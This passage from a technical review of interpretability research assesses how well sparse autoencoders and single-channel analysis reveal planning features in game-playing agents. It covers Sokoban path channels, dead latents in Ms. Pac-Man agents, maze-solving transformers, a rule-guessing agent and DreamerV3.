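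This supports Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are better for discovering properties than for detecting ones already named. However, the last layer has only 32 channels, and four of them activate across the whole board depending on the next move. Someone looking through the channel maps would probably have found this pattern about as quickly as someone searching through hundreds of latents.

For seven properties in one layer, a single channel detected the property about as well as, or better than, the latent the researchers picked. They picked both the SAE and the latents partly by eye, which should have favoured the SAE, so the negative result is credible for these seven properties. The comparison does not cover the hundreds of other latents, and it tests only detection, as the researchers report no edits that use a latent to change the agent's moves.

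Each SAE also takes as input the activations of one layer, at one square, at one moment, so it can represent a long route, or a plan built up over several steps, only if the network already stores a summary of it at a single square. The later study found that the network does store such summaries, mostly in layers that the published SAE examples do not cover.

### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the 96 channels of the three layers into groups:

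| Group | Channels | Where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in a given direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in a given direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Routes in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's square (4) or the whole board (4), according to the next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, with some boxes or the agent |
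| No label | 21 | Unclear |

They call the 59 channels in the first three groups path channels. Suppose a box must go two squares to the right and then one down. A box-right channel is active at the box's square and the next square to the right, and a box-down channel is active at the square where the box turns down. Together, the activations at these three squares encode the route, but no single square contains all of it.

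Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this by using short-term channels for moves within roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. Once the first box has passed, the second box's move shifts from a long-term channel to a short-term one. An SAE trained on single moments could learn a latent for each time range, but it would not show the move shifting between them.

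To test whether path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory by replacing their values with what the network would have computed from the previous frame alone, starting from a blank state. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the path channels outnumber the others, they also tested a random 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

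They also edited channels to change the agent's moves, counting a case as a success if any alternative direction worked. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the agent-movement channels succeeded in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The lower rate for the agent-movement channels is unsurprising because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Editing the next-action channels that cover the whole board succeeded in 99.7% of cases, as expected, because the final layers read the move from them.

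The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found the same structure in all of them. In each network, an automatic version of the labelling identified 28 to 36 channels for planned and next moves.

### Obstacles and dead ends

The filters between path channels extend the routes. One kind adds activation to the box-right channel one square to the right of an existing activation in that channel. Another kind extends routes backward from the target, and others turn routes by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The filters that extend routes straight have larger weights, so the network tends to turn a route only where it cannot continue straight.

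On their own, these filters would extend a route through walls and past targets. The encoded frame and the channels for fixed objects prevent this by adding negative values to the path channels at those places. Every channel whose hand label mentions walls also responds to something else, such as boxes. The network has little need to remember walls, because every layer receives the current frame again on each run. Much of what the hidden state holds about an obstacle is its effect on nearby routes. An SAE on this network might therefore have no clear "wall" latent, even though the agent steers boxes around walls without trouble.

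Negative values also remove routes that turn out to be blocked. The filters that carry activation back along a route carry negative values too. As a simplified example, take a route of four squares with values 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8, where the last square is against an obstacle that holds it at −0.8. Let each update replace the other values with the average of the square and the next one along:

| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
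|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.43 | −0.73 | −0.80 |
| 5 | −0.20 | −0.58 | −0.76 | −0.80 |

After five updates the whole route is negative, including the box's square, so the network can try another direction. The real filters work the same way, except that they have learned weights and their outputs pass through the gates.

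Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative value positive and checking whether the neighbouring square on the route kept its activation. It did in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the fact that negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as settling the choice between two open routes. At any one square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, and only the strongest stays active. When they set the filters responsible for this to zero on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

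The values in path channels therefore work like scores for candidate routes, including some that the network will reject. This complicates any SAE study that uses the agent's later moves as the correct answers. A latent for "this route is blocked" would be active at squares where no move happens later, so it would look like a poor detector of moves even if it represented the network accurately. A Top-K SAE might also drop the weaker of two competing routes from its reconstruction, which would hide the competition.

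### Working from the channels

The 2025 paper does not discuss SAEs, although several of the same researchers had trained them on this network a year earlier. Channels had clear advantages for the paper's purposes. The network has only 96, few enough for people to inspect every one. Its gates also multiply channels entry by entry, which encourages features to align with single channels, as activation functions do in an ordinary convolutional network.

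The paper is also mainly about the filters, and filters connect channels to channels. Once the channels have names, a researcher can look up the weights from "box right" to "box down" and see a turn. With latents, those weights would have to be worked out. If $W_\delta$ is the 32×32 matrix of weights from one square to the square at offset $\delta$, latent $i$ has decoder direction $d_i$ and latent $k$ has encoder weights $e_k$, then the connection between them is roughly

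$$e_k^{\top} W_\delta\, d_i .$$

This leaves out the gates, the competition among latents in Top-K, and the SAE's reconstruction error. These omissions might be worth accepting for a network in heavy superposition.

How far this network is from that state remains unclear. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 channels and describe another 29 as mixtures of directions, so more than half of the channels have no single simple meaning. They also predicted each channel's values from 17 labelled properties of the board and of future moves. For box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.66, which accounts for a little under half of the variance. For the combined path channels it was 0.48, or about a quarter. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no properties cannot capture a value that grows gradually or a route the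 network later rejects, but much of what the channels represent is still unlabelled.

The published SAE results cover little of this material. All seven latents come from the last layer, which contains only four of the 20 box-movement channels, and none of the seven represents a future box move. The other 16 channels are in the first two layers. The SAEs for those layers are also public, but no one appears to have scored their latents against the path channels.

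## Ms. Pac-Man: unused latents across 24 agents

The SAE results for Heist and Sokoban each come from a single agent, so they can't show whether a second agent trained on the same game would give a similar dictionary. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, trained SAEs on 24 separately trained Ms. Pac-Man agents. This is apparently the only study of small game-playing agents to do so. Ms. Pac-Man is an Atari 2600 game and isn't part of Procgen, but it poses a similar problem because the player must find a way through a maze to dots and power-ups while avoiding ghosts.

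The paper comes from MIT PRIMES, a research programme for school students, and appeared in workshop proceedings. Its main finding is that most latents never activate, and that the number that do is related to how well the agent plays. DuPlessie suggests that this number may reflect how many features the game requires. However, it also depends heavily on how the SAE is trained, and the study did little to rule that explanation out.

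### One autoencoder per agent

Each agent is a deep Q-network (DQN). For each available action, the network estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

Each network has fewer than 880,000 parameters, with three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers of 512 units, and nine outputs, one for each joystick position. The networks choose an action on every fifth frame and receive only that frame as input. Ms. Pac-Man is deterministic, so an agent could memorise a good sequence of moves. To prevent this, DuPlessie repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time and replaced some of the other actions with random ones. After 20,000 games of training, the agents' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points.

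Each agent played another 20,000 games, with the repeated actions but no random ones, to generate data for its SAE. The SAE takes the activations of one 512-unit layer as input and has 2,048 latents, an expansion factor of 4. Top-K limits it to 50 active latents per frame. Because the layer is fully connected, the SAE receives one vector for the whole frame instead of one per position. A latent can therefore combine information from distant parts of the screen, but it has no activation map to compare with the maze.

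Across 2,500 test games, about 70% to 85% of each SAE's latents were dead, leaving roughly 310 to 610 live ones. 17 of the 24 SAEs had fewer live latents than the layer has units, although the dictionary is meant to be larger than the layer.

### What individual latents respond to

DuPlessie inspected several latents by hand and describes two. Latent 748 is active on 7.97% of frames, most strongly when the player leaves the bottom right corner after collecting a power-up. It makes moves down or right less likely and moves up or left more likely. This makes sense because by then the player has usually collected many of the points on the right.

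The label may be too specific. Every game starts in the same maze, so "leaving this corner" and "has just collected a power-up" usually occur together, as the cheese and the corner do in the Maze levels. Painting the power-up back into the frame could show which of them the latent depends on.

Latent 63 is active on 0.56% of frames, in two different situations. In the more common one, it encourages the agent to move up and to the right, towards a power-up in the top right corner. In the other, it encourages moving right and discourages moving left, which may help the agent eat a nearby ghost. DuPlessie counts this as a failure to separate two concepts, and finds it puzzling because the SAE had well over a thousand unused latents and could have used one of them if separating the two had been beneficial.

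But a dead latent can't learn to take over one of the situations, because its encoder weights receive no gradient, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) explain in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. It revives only if changes to other parts of the SAE happen to reactivate it.

The choice of *K* could also be responsible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data made from five known features, with two present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five, but one with an L0 of 1.8 blended correlated features even though it started from the correct solution. Setting L0 too high also caused blending in a larger example. No one knows the right *K* for these agents, and 50 could be too high or too low.

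A third possibility is that latent 63 represents an action, since both situations call for moving right. If the SAE reads the last layer before the output, latent $i$ adds

$$z_i\,W_{\mathrm{out}}\,d_i$$

to the nine estimates, where $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ holds the output weights. The latent's value changes the size of this effect but not its pattern. A latent for "go right" would then be active in every situation that calls for it, and would look like a mixture to someone who sorted frames by what they show. The two effects that DuPlessie reports seem to differ in more than size, however, which would fit better if the SAE read the earlier of the two 512-unit layers. The paper calls the layer "final" in one place and "second-to-last" in another.

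### The 2024 version

An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, used only one SAE and one agent, whose average score was 2,227. About 80% of the SAE's latents were dead over 1,000 test games. The paper describes two latents. Latent 55 is active when the player travels left along the bottom of the maze, and latent 1410 is active when the player loses its last life.

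DuPlessie found latent 1410 especially interesting because the game ignores the joystick after the last life, so recognising that moment seems to bring the agent no benefit. DuPlessie concluded that an SAE can reveal an understanding of the game that the agent's behaviour does not. But a DQN learns by predicting future reward, and there is none after the last life, so learning to recognise that moment makes its predictions more accurate even though no action matters.

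DuPlessie also concluded that the network must store this feature in superposition, but finding a latent for it doesn't show that. One of the 512 units might respond to the lost life as well as the latent does. Neither version reports a search through single units or scores them against the latents, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban. The ReLU gives features a reason to align with units, as it does in the other agents, although the 2026 paper says there is none.

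The 2024 version concludes that the research "proves" SAEs can provide insight into such agents. The more cautious 2026 version concludes that SAEs consistently found interpretable features but were generally less effective than work on language models would predict. The relation between live latents and score is new in the 2026 version.

### Live latents and score

The lowest-scoring agents tended to have either very few or very many live latents, while the highest-scoring agents tended to have a number in between. DuPlessie's slides for a talk, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025), give the range for the best agents as 400 to 550. DuPlessie had expected agents with more live latents to play better, assuming that more latents mean more complex reasoning.

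A quadratic curve through the 24 points has an R² of 0.332, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in score. Adjusting for the two extra coefficients in the curve lowers this to 0.268. The test of significance compares the variation that the curve explains with what remains:

$$F = \frac{R^2/2}{(1-R^2)/21} \approx 5.2, \qquad p = 0.0146 .$$

The 21 is the number of agents minus the curve's three coefficients. A *p*-value of 0.0146 means that unrelated data would give a fit at least this good about once in 68 attempts, if the researcher chose the curve in advance. DuPlessie seems to have chosen it after seeing the plot, since the expected relation was a rising one. Across four independent analyses, unrelated data would give at least one result this strong nearly 6% of the time.

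The falling side of the curve also depends on very few agents, so a few more could change the shape considerably. Only seven SAEs had 512 or more live latents, and some of those may lie within the best range.

Because each agent has only one SAE, the study can't separate differences between agents from differences between SAE training runs. A second SAE on the same agent might have 50 more live latents, or 200 more. Such random variation would usually hide a relation with score rather than create one, so it doesn't account for the curve. But we can infer little about a particular agent from the fact that its SAE has 450 live latents. Training three SAEs on each of the 24 agents would give an estimate of both kinds of variation.

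Even if the relation is real, it could have a simple cause, such as the length of the games. DuPlessie fixed the number of games, not the number of frames, and weak agents probably die sooner. Their SAEs would then have less training data and fewer situations in which a latent could activate during testing. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that SAEs on a weather-forecasting network needed more data to reduce dead latents when *K* was low, especially if many latents were dead.

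Inactive units in the layer itself are another possible cause. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the share of nearly inactive units in DQNs rises steadily during training on Atari games, and *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, links such units to lower scores. An agent with many inactive units would give its SAE less to represent, and might also play badly. Counting the active units among the 512 would test this without an SAE. If that count predicted the score as well as the number of unused latents does, the SAE would add nothing to the prediction.

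### Whether live latents count features

DuPlessie suggests that SAEs trained on the best agents may capture the "optimal" or "true" number of features needed for the game, and that the dead latents may simply be unnecessary. If so, the live latents should at least be good candidates for features. The limit of 50 active latents makes this doubtful for many of them. If every frame uses all 50 slots, the average live latent is active on a share of frames equal to 50 divided by the number of live latents:

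| Dead latents | Live latents | Average share of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,048 | 2.4% |
| 70% | 614 | 8.1% |
| 75% | 512 | 9.8% |
| 80% | 410 | 12.2% |
| 85% | 307 | 16.3% |

DuPlessie considers latents that are active on more than roughly 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. With 410 live latents, the average live latent is above that threshold. Some could still be interpretable, because a few latents that are nearly always active can raise the average. If 30 latents were active on every frame, the other 380 would share the remaining 20 slots and be active on 5.3% of frames on average. But the four latents described in the two versions are active on 0.56% to 7.97% of frames, so they are probably not typical of the live latents.

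The 10% threshold may be too strict. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that many latents above it are meaningful in language models, such as those that track position in a sentence. The player's position in the maze is relevant on every frame, so latents that track it might also exceed the threshold. However, the paper found that these frequent latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. If that happens here, the number of live latents overstates the number of separate quantities they represent.

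A more basic problem is that the number of live latents depends on how the SAE is trained, which should not be true of a real count of features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents were dead on language models without any remedy. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both changes, 7% were dead in their largest SAE. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), the auxiliary loss alone reduced the dead latents from about 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 on the same data. Without it, raising *K* from 64 to 256 reduced them to about 374.

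DuPlessie reports using Top-K and a learned bias that the SAE subtracts from its input, but doesn't mention an auxiliary loss or resampling, which restarts dead latents with new weights. An unused share of 70% to 85% is not unusual compared with the 90% that Gao and colleagues saw without such remedies, and it may be due more to how the SAEs were trained than to Ms. Pac-Man. However, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used an auxiliary loss on artificial data and still found latents that almost never activated when L0 was low, which it attributes to SAEs settling into poor solutions.

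Simon and colleagues offer a way to estimate how many latents would be dead before training even begins. Let $\mu$ be the layer's average activation vector and $\sigma$ the vector of its units' standard deviations. The ratio $\rho = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$ measures how far the activations lie from zero compared with how much they vary. When it is large, the latents that happen to point along the average win the slots on nearly every frame, and the others never get one. For an SAE with $m$ latents, the expected share of dead latents at the start is roughly

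$$\Phi\Big(t - \frac{C}{\rho}\Big), \qquad t = \Phi^{-1}\Big(1 - \frac{K}{m}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. With $K$ = 50 and $m$ = 2,048, $t$ is about 1.97. Ratios between about 3 and 4.6 would then give 70% to 85% dead latents, the range that DuPlessie found after training.

No one appears to have measured this ratio for DuPlessie's agents. The calculation also describes only the start of training, and latents can revive later. In Simon and colleagues' tests on artificial data, a learned bias absorbed nearly all of the average within about 200,000 training steps when the ratio was 5 or less, but took far longer at higher ratios. Subtracting the average beforehand avoided most of the problem in nearly every network they tried.

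A similar claim about Atari agents has already failed this kind of test. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. In the next layer, 1 to 11 of the 64 units stayed active in Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. Norton concluded that the number of active units reflected the game's complexity, although it did not in agents trained in the ordinary way.

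Four months later, Norton (2026) withdrew that conclusion in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*. Subtracting the average screen from every Pong frame raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63, although the game was the same. The median ratio of average to variation, measured after the random layers, was 27.5 in Pong, 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders, so the ratio fit the order of the games as well as complexity did. Norton also trained SAEs on the language model GPT-2 without the usual remedies for dead latents. At a high learning rate, subtracting the average activation lowered the share of dead latents from 40.7% to 0.5%.

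DuPlessie's 2025 slides list other possible explanations for the dead latents, including that the SAEs fail to generalise. Retraining SAEs on the same 24 agents could help to decide between them. If about 400 to 550 latents stayed live on the best agents after subtracting the average, adding an auxiliary loss and changing both *K* and the dictionary size, that number would be much less likely to be a product of SAE training.

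## Maze transformers, a rule-guessing agent and a world model: contrasting cases

The agents described so far all process their game's input with convolutional layers. Researchers have also looked for sparse, interpretable features in three other kinds of system. The first is a pair of transformers that learned from solved examples, without any reward, to write out routes through mazes. The second is an agent that learned partly by reinforcement but receives its game as a sequence of symbols. The third is DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent with a separate network that predicts what happens next.

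The maze transformers provide the clearest evidence so far that an SAE's latents can represent part of a maze and change the route the model takes through it. In one of the two transformers, though, much of the same structure was already visible in the attention heads.

### Mazes written as text

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token in its input sequence, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention heads inside the layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

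In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) wrote each maze as a list of connections, or pairs of neighbouring squares with no wall between them. Each connection takes four tokens: a square, a link symbol, the other square and a semicolon. The connections come in random order, followed by the start, the target and the shortest route, square by square. The transformer learns to predict the next token, so after training it can write the route.

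The training mazes had no loops and measured 5×5 or 6×6 squares within a 7×7 grid. The researchers studied the best transformer they had found for each of two ways of tracking a token's position in the sequence. "Stan" learns a separate vector for every position and solves 96.6% of mazes. "Terry" uses rotary embeddings, which express position as a rotation inside the attention heads, and solves 94.3%. Both have six layers, 512-dimensional vectors and about 19 million parameters.

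### From latents to connections

The SAEs take the residual stream after the first layer as input, one token at a time. With an expansion factor of 4, each has 2,048 latents. On an average token, about 28 are active in Stan and 21 in Terry. An SAE that copied all 512 numbers in its input would need hundreds of active latents, so the main doubt about the Heist SAEs, that they might just copy their input, doesn't apply here.

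Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction left the average error per token unchanged, at 6.35 for Stan and 8.18 for Terry. This is a weak test for Terry, because setting the activations to zero raised the error only to 8.52. It is a stronger test for Stan, where the error rose to 8.61.

Spies and colleagues first looked for the latents for a given connection by comparing mazes with and without it. This worked for only some connections. Adding a connection can change the route, so latents related to the route changed too, and the relevant latents did not all change by the same amount.

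They then trained a decision tree to detect each connection from the latents at the semicolon right after it. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no questions, here of the form "is this latent above this value?" Each tree learned from 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. The latents in a tree's questions are the ones that identify the connection.

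In Terry, the trees needed only one latent per connection. Latent 250, for example, represents the connection between squares (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, they used two latents for each connection, one specific to it and one, latent 1422, shared by all connections. A second SAE trained on Stan showed the same pattern. Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan does not fully separate a connection from its place in the list.

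Spies and colleagues argue that SAEs suit this task better than probes because they require no assumptions about how the network represents the maze. This holds for training the SAE, but the decision trees needed a label for every connection. A 7×7 grid has 84 possible connections, so connection latents make up only about 4% of Terry's 2,048 latents. The most common kind of latent in both transformers was more diffuse and harder to interpret.

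### What the attention heads had shown

Before training the SAEs, the researchers noticed that some first-layer heads gather information about each connection at the semicolon that follows it. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon to the squares just before it. In Stan, one of these heads attends mostly to squares whose coordinates add up to an even number, another to squares with an odd sum, and the third splits its attention between the two. One of any two neighbouring squares has an even sum and the other an odd one, so together the heads pick up both ends of a connection.

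This makes it possible to compute a direction for each connection from the transformer's weights and attention, without an SAE:

$$\sum_{h,c} a_c^h\, W_{OV}^h\, t_c .$$

Here $t_c$ is the vector for square $c$, $W_{OV}^h$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to what it copies, and $a_c^h$ is head $h$'s attention to square $c$. The sum runs over Stan's three heads and the two squares.

For Stan, these directions agreed very well with the SAE's, but only after the researchers corrected for the shared latent by subtracting 0.6 times its direction. They chose 0.6 because it gave the best agreement, which slightly inflates the result. But tuning one number is unlikely to produce a match for dozens of connections, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

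They also replaced each head's output at the semicolon with that head's average output over 500 examples that lacked the connection, and measured how the latents changed. In Stan, each head mostly affected the latents for the squares it had seemed to handle. In Terry, the effects were clear but formed no obvious pattern. The SAE was therefore more useful in Terry, where it found a clean latent for each connection even though the heads' roles were hard to separate. In Stan, researchers could have found most of the same directions by studying the heads.

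The formula is a sum of one part for each square, so Stan may store the two squares rather than the connection between them. The SAE would probably learn connection latents either way, because the L1 penalty favours merging features that occur together, as with the cheese and its corner. If Stan stores the squares as orthogonal vectors of equal length, the directions for two connections that share a square should have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, which would be easy to check.

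Stan's heads behave oddly beyond about the 100th token, where they attend five and seven tokens back, to the previous connection. The decision trees always use the semicolon right after a connection, so they may use the wrong position for connections late in a long list. A loop-free 5×5 maze has at most 24 connections, or 96 tokens, so only the larger training mazes had connections that far along.

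### Adding and removing connections

To test whether the latents affect the route, Spies and colleagues edited them in 200 examples for each connection. To add a connection, they set its latent to its highest value in a small dataset, and did so at every semicolon because a connection missing from the list has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its latent to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the transformer then behaved as if the maze had changed accordingly.

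This is a stricter test than the one in Heist, which counted sending the agent to any of several objects as an effect. Here the new route has to fit one particular change to the maze, and a random disturbance would rarely produce such a route. The values also stay within the latent's normal range, although the latent is not normally active at every semicolon.

Adding connections generally worked better than removing them, but only the results from Terry are evidence of a difference between the two. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals in none. However, the removal test starts from a maze with an extra connection, and Stan cannot solve mazes with more connections than it saw in training, so its score of zero is not evidence about the latents.

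Spies and colleagues suggest that the transformers rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. The design of the test could also explain the difference. Setting a latent to zero at the semicolons leaves the connection's two squares in the text, where later layers can still use them. Also, the target stays reachable after a connection on the route is removed only if the maze has a loop, and the training mazes never had one.

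The size of the edit also matters, as most edits worked less well when the researchers used a fixed value of 10 for every addition. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), the latent's highest recorded value was about 4.7 in Terry and 12 in Stan, so a value of 10 was more than twice Terry's recorded maximum.

Those edits gave Stan more connections than it could handle when they were given as text, yet it still found the right route in 35% of cases. Its difficulty with larger mazes therefore seems to come at least partly from processing a longer list of connections, and less from planning with an extra one.

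### Whether probes would have been enough

Before the SAE work, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained linear probes on the vector of a single token, the marker that starts the route, and could reconstruct the whole maze from it. Their best results came from the second layer of a transformer with 9.6 million parameters. However, this does not show that the transformer uses that information, and attempts to change the route by editing activations along the probes' directions had little success.

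Spies and colleagues think Stan's shared latent explains this. A probe for one connection would also pick up part of that latent, number 1422, so editing along the probe's direction would disturb a latent that every connection depends on. They conclude that probes would not have been enough for at least some transformers. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the earlier probes used a different token in different transformers, and Spies and colleagues report no edits with probe directions on Stan or Terry.

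A later result shows that directions found from labelled data can work well in a similar task. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that writes a taxi's moves from one intersection to the next. The researchers used both probes and differences between averages to find a direction for each intersection. Mid-journey, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position and added the one for another intersection. In 200 test scenes, the transformer then chose the right move for the new position 93.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for random intersections and 0% without an edit.

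This result means that control over a navigating transformer is no longer evidence that an SAE was needed. It does not settle whether one was needed for Stan, because the taxi's position is a different kind of information from a connection in a maze.

### An agent that guesses the rule

Stan and Terry never received a reward. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer that did. Its task was the Game of Hidden Rules, in which the player sorts nine objects into four buckets. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each move, and accepted objects leave the board. In the version they studied, one of two rules applies for the whole episode:

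| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent can't tell from the board which of the two rules applies, so its first move is a guess. Each shape goes to a different bucket under each rule, so if the agent follows one rule and its move is rejected, it should switch to the other. An ideal player would therefore average half a rejected move per episode.

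The agent has six layers and vectors of 256 numbers, and it receives up to eight earlier rounds along with the current board. It first learned to name valid objects by imitating successful moves from a script, then trained by reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes. Tan and colleagues show example episodes, which are qualitative evidence, in which the agent tries one rule and switches after a rejection.

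### An SAE that also predicts the action

For each move, the agent names the object's two coordinates and then the bucket. Tan and colleagues trained the SAE on the vectors at these three decision points, with an unusual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert_2^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1 .$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty. In the third, $\ell$ contains the agent's scores for its possible actions, and $G$ is a linear layer that predicts those scores from the latents. This term directly trains the SAE to represent the agent's next choice, including the bucket.

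Tan and colleagues score a property such as "the agent chose bucket 2" by selecting every latent whose precision for it is at least a threshold $\tau$. Recall is the share of cases with the property in which at least one selected latent is active. They average recall over thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98 to get a normalised area under the curve, which is 1 if recall is 1 at every threshold. Group precision is the share of cases with at least one active selected latent in which the property holds.

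| Properties | Area under recall curve | Recall at τ = 0.8 | Group precision at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

The latents selected for the buckets have a group precision of 0.513, so as a group they are wrong nearly half the time, even though the perfect area for the buckets looks like the best result. This can happen even when each latent is at least 80% precise. Suppose four latents are all active on the same 80 correct cases, and each is also active on 20 wrong cases of its own. Each has a precision of 0.8, but together they cover 80 correct and 80 wrong cases, so the group's precision is 0.5.

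The shapes have a higher F1 score, which combines recall and group precision, at roughly 0.75 compared with 0.68 for the buckets. The shape result is also more informative because the extra loss term does not directly reward the SAE for representing the shape. It does reward the SAE for representing the bucket, since the action scores cover coordinates and buckets.

The large dictionary also helps recall. One latent is number 8720, so the SAE has at least 34 times as many latents as the vector has entries. Suppose 8,720 meaningless latents were each active on one random decision out of the 10,000 in the test data. Any latent active on a true case would have a precision of 1, and together these latents would catch about 58% of true cases if the same decisions were used for selection and scoring. The low group precision suggests that the real latents are not like this, but the example shows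 why a high recall needs a baseline for comparison.

Tan and colleagues give no scores for comparison from the 256 raw units, probes, random directions, or an SAE trained without the action term. In Sokoban, single channels detected most properties better than the latents did, and raw units could well do the same here. The bucket should be especially easy to find without an SAE, because the agent's choice must be available at the point where it names the bucket.

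The scores also don't cover the rule, which the agent has to work out. Tan and colleagues describe one latent that is active when the agent's first move is to put a circle in bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time, and another that is active when the agent successfully moves a square to bucket 2. Both latents could just represent particular actions. A latent for "rule 2 applies" should be active whatever shape the agent picks, and increasing its activation should make the agent switch rules without first having a move rejected. Tan and colleagues report no such edits.

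### Sparse codes in Dreamer

"World model" has two meanings in this literature. Spies and colleagues use it for a transformer's internal representation of a maze. In the Dreamer family of agents, it means a separate network that learns to predict future observations and rewards, so that the policy can practise on imagined rollouts. Its state has two parts, a recurrent vector $h$ and a sampled code $z$:

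$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the last action and $z_t$ depends on $h_t$ and the current image.

In the undated preprint *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, Saldyt and Zand looked for nameable features in DreamerV3 as it played Crafter, a survival game on a grid with materials such as grass, wood and rock. They correlated the numbers in $h$ with the materials in view. In the ordinary agent, each material was spread over many numbers. With what they call a sparse autoencoder, a material tended to appear in a single number, and the agent earned slightly less reward.

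The lower reward shows that the method changed the agent, which an SAE in the usual sense would not do. Saldyt and Zand propose adding a sparsity penalty to the world model's own training loss, so their result is about training an agent to use a sparser code and is not evidence that an SAE can uncover the features of an already trained agent. They present the result as qualitative, with example plots of the correlations but no overall score.

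DreamerV3's memory may already be sparse without a sparsity penalty. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) found that the agent relies on sparse memory representations and that as little as 0.16% of its parameters can be enough for full performance on the task. That percentage counts weights, whereas sparsity in an SAE refers to active units. But if a few units hold a memory, a researcher could look at them directly, as Mini and colleagues did with the channels in Maze. The representations of materials that Saldyt and Zand studied were spread out, but those materials were visible on the screen, and the agent may store what it sees differently from what it has to remember.

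Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit in *One Lens, Many Worlds* that may lead to a proper SAE study of Dreamer. It provides SAEs and patching for several kinds of world model, including three versions of Dreamer. So far they have demonstrated it only on I-JEPA, a network that learns from images and takes no actions, and they describe the full-scale work on Dreamer as in progress.

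### Width, tokens and labels

The transformers' vectors have 256 or 512 numbers, compared with 32 channels in the Heist and Sokoban agents. The extra width should make superposition less necessary, since Stan and Terry have room for each of the 84 connections to have its own direction at right angles to the rest. An SAE can still be useful because the residual stream, unlike a convolutional layer, has no activation function to line features up with single units. A feature can therefore lie along any direction, and someone checking the numbers one by one, as researchers did with the channels in Maze and Sokoban, might miss it.

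Writing the maze as tokens also helps the SAE. Each connection has its own semicolon and is either in the list or not, which suits latents that are either active or inactive. Positions in a convolutional layer are less tidy and may hold quantities, like those that seemed to distinguish the keys in Heist.

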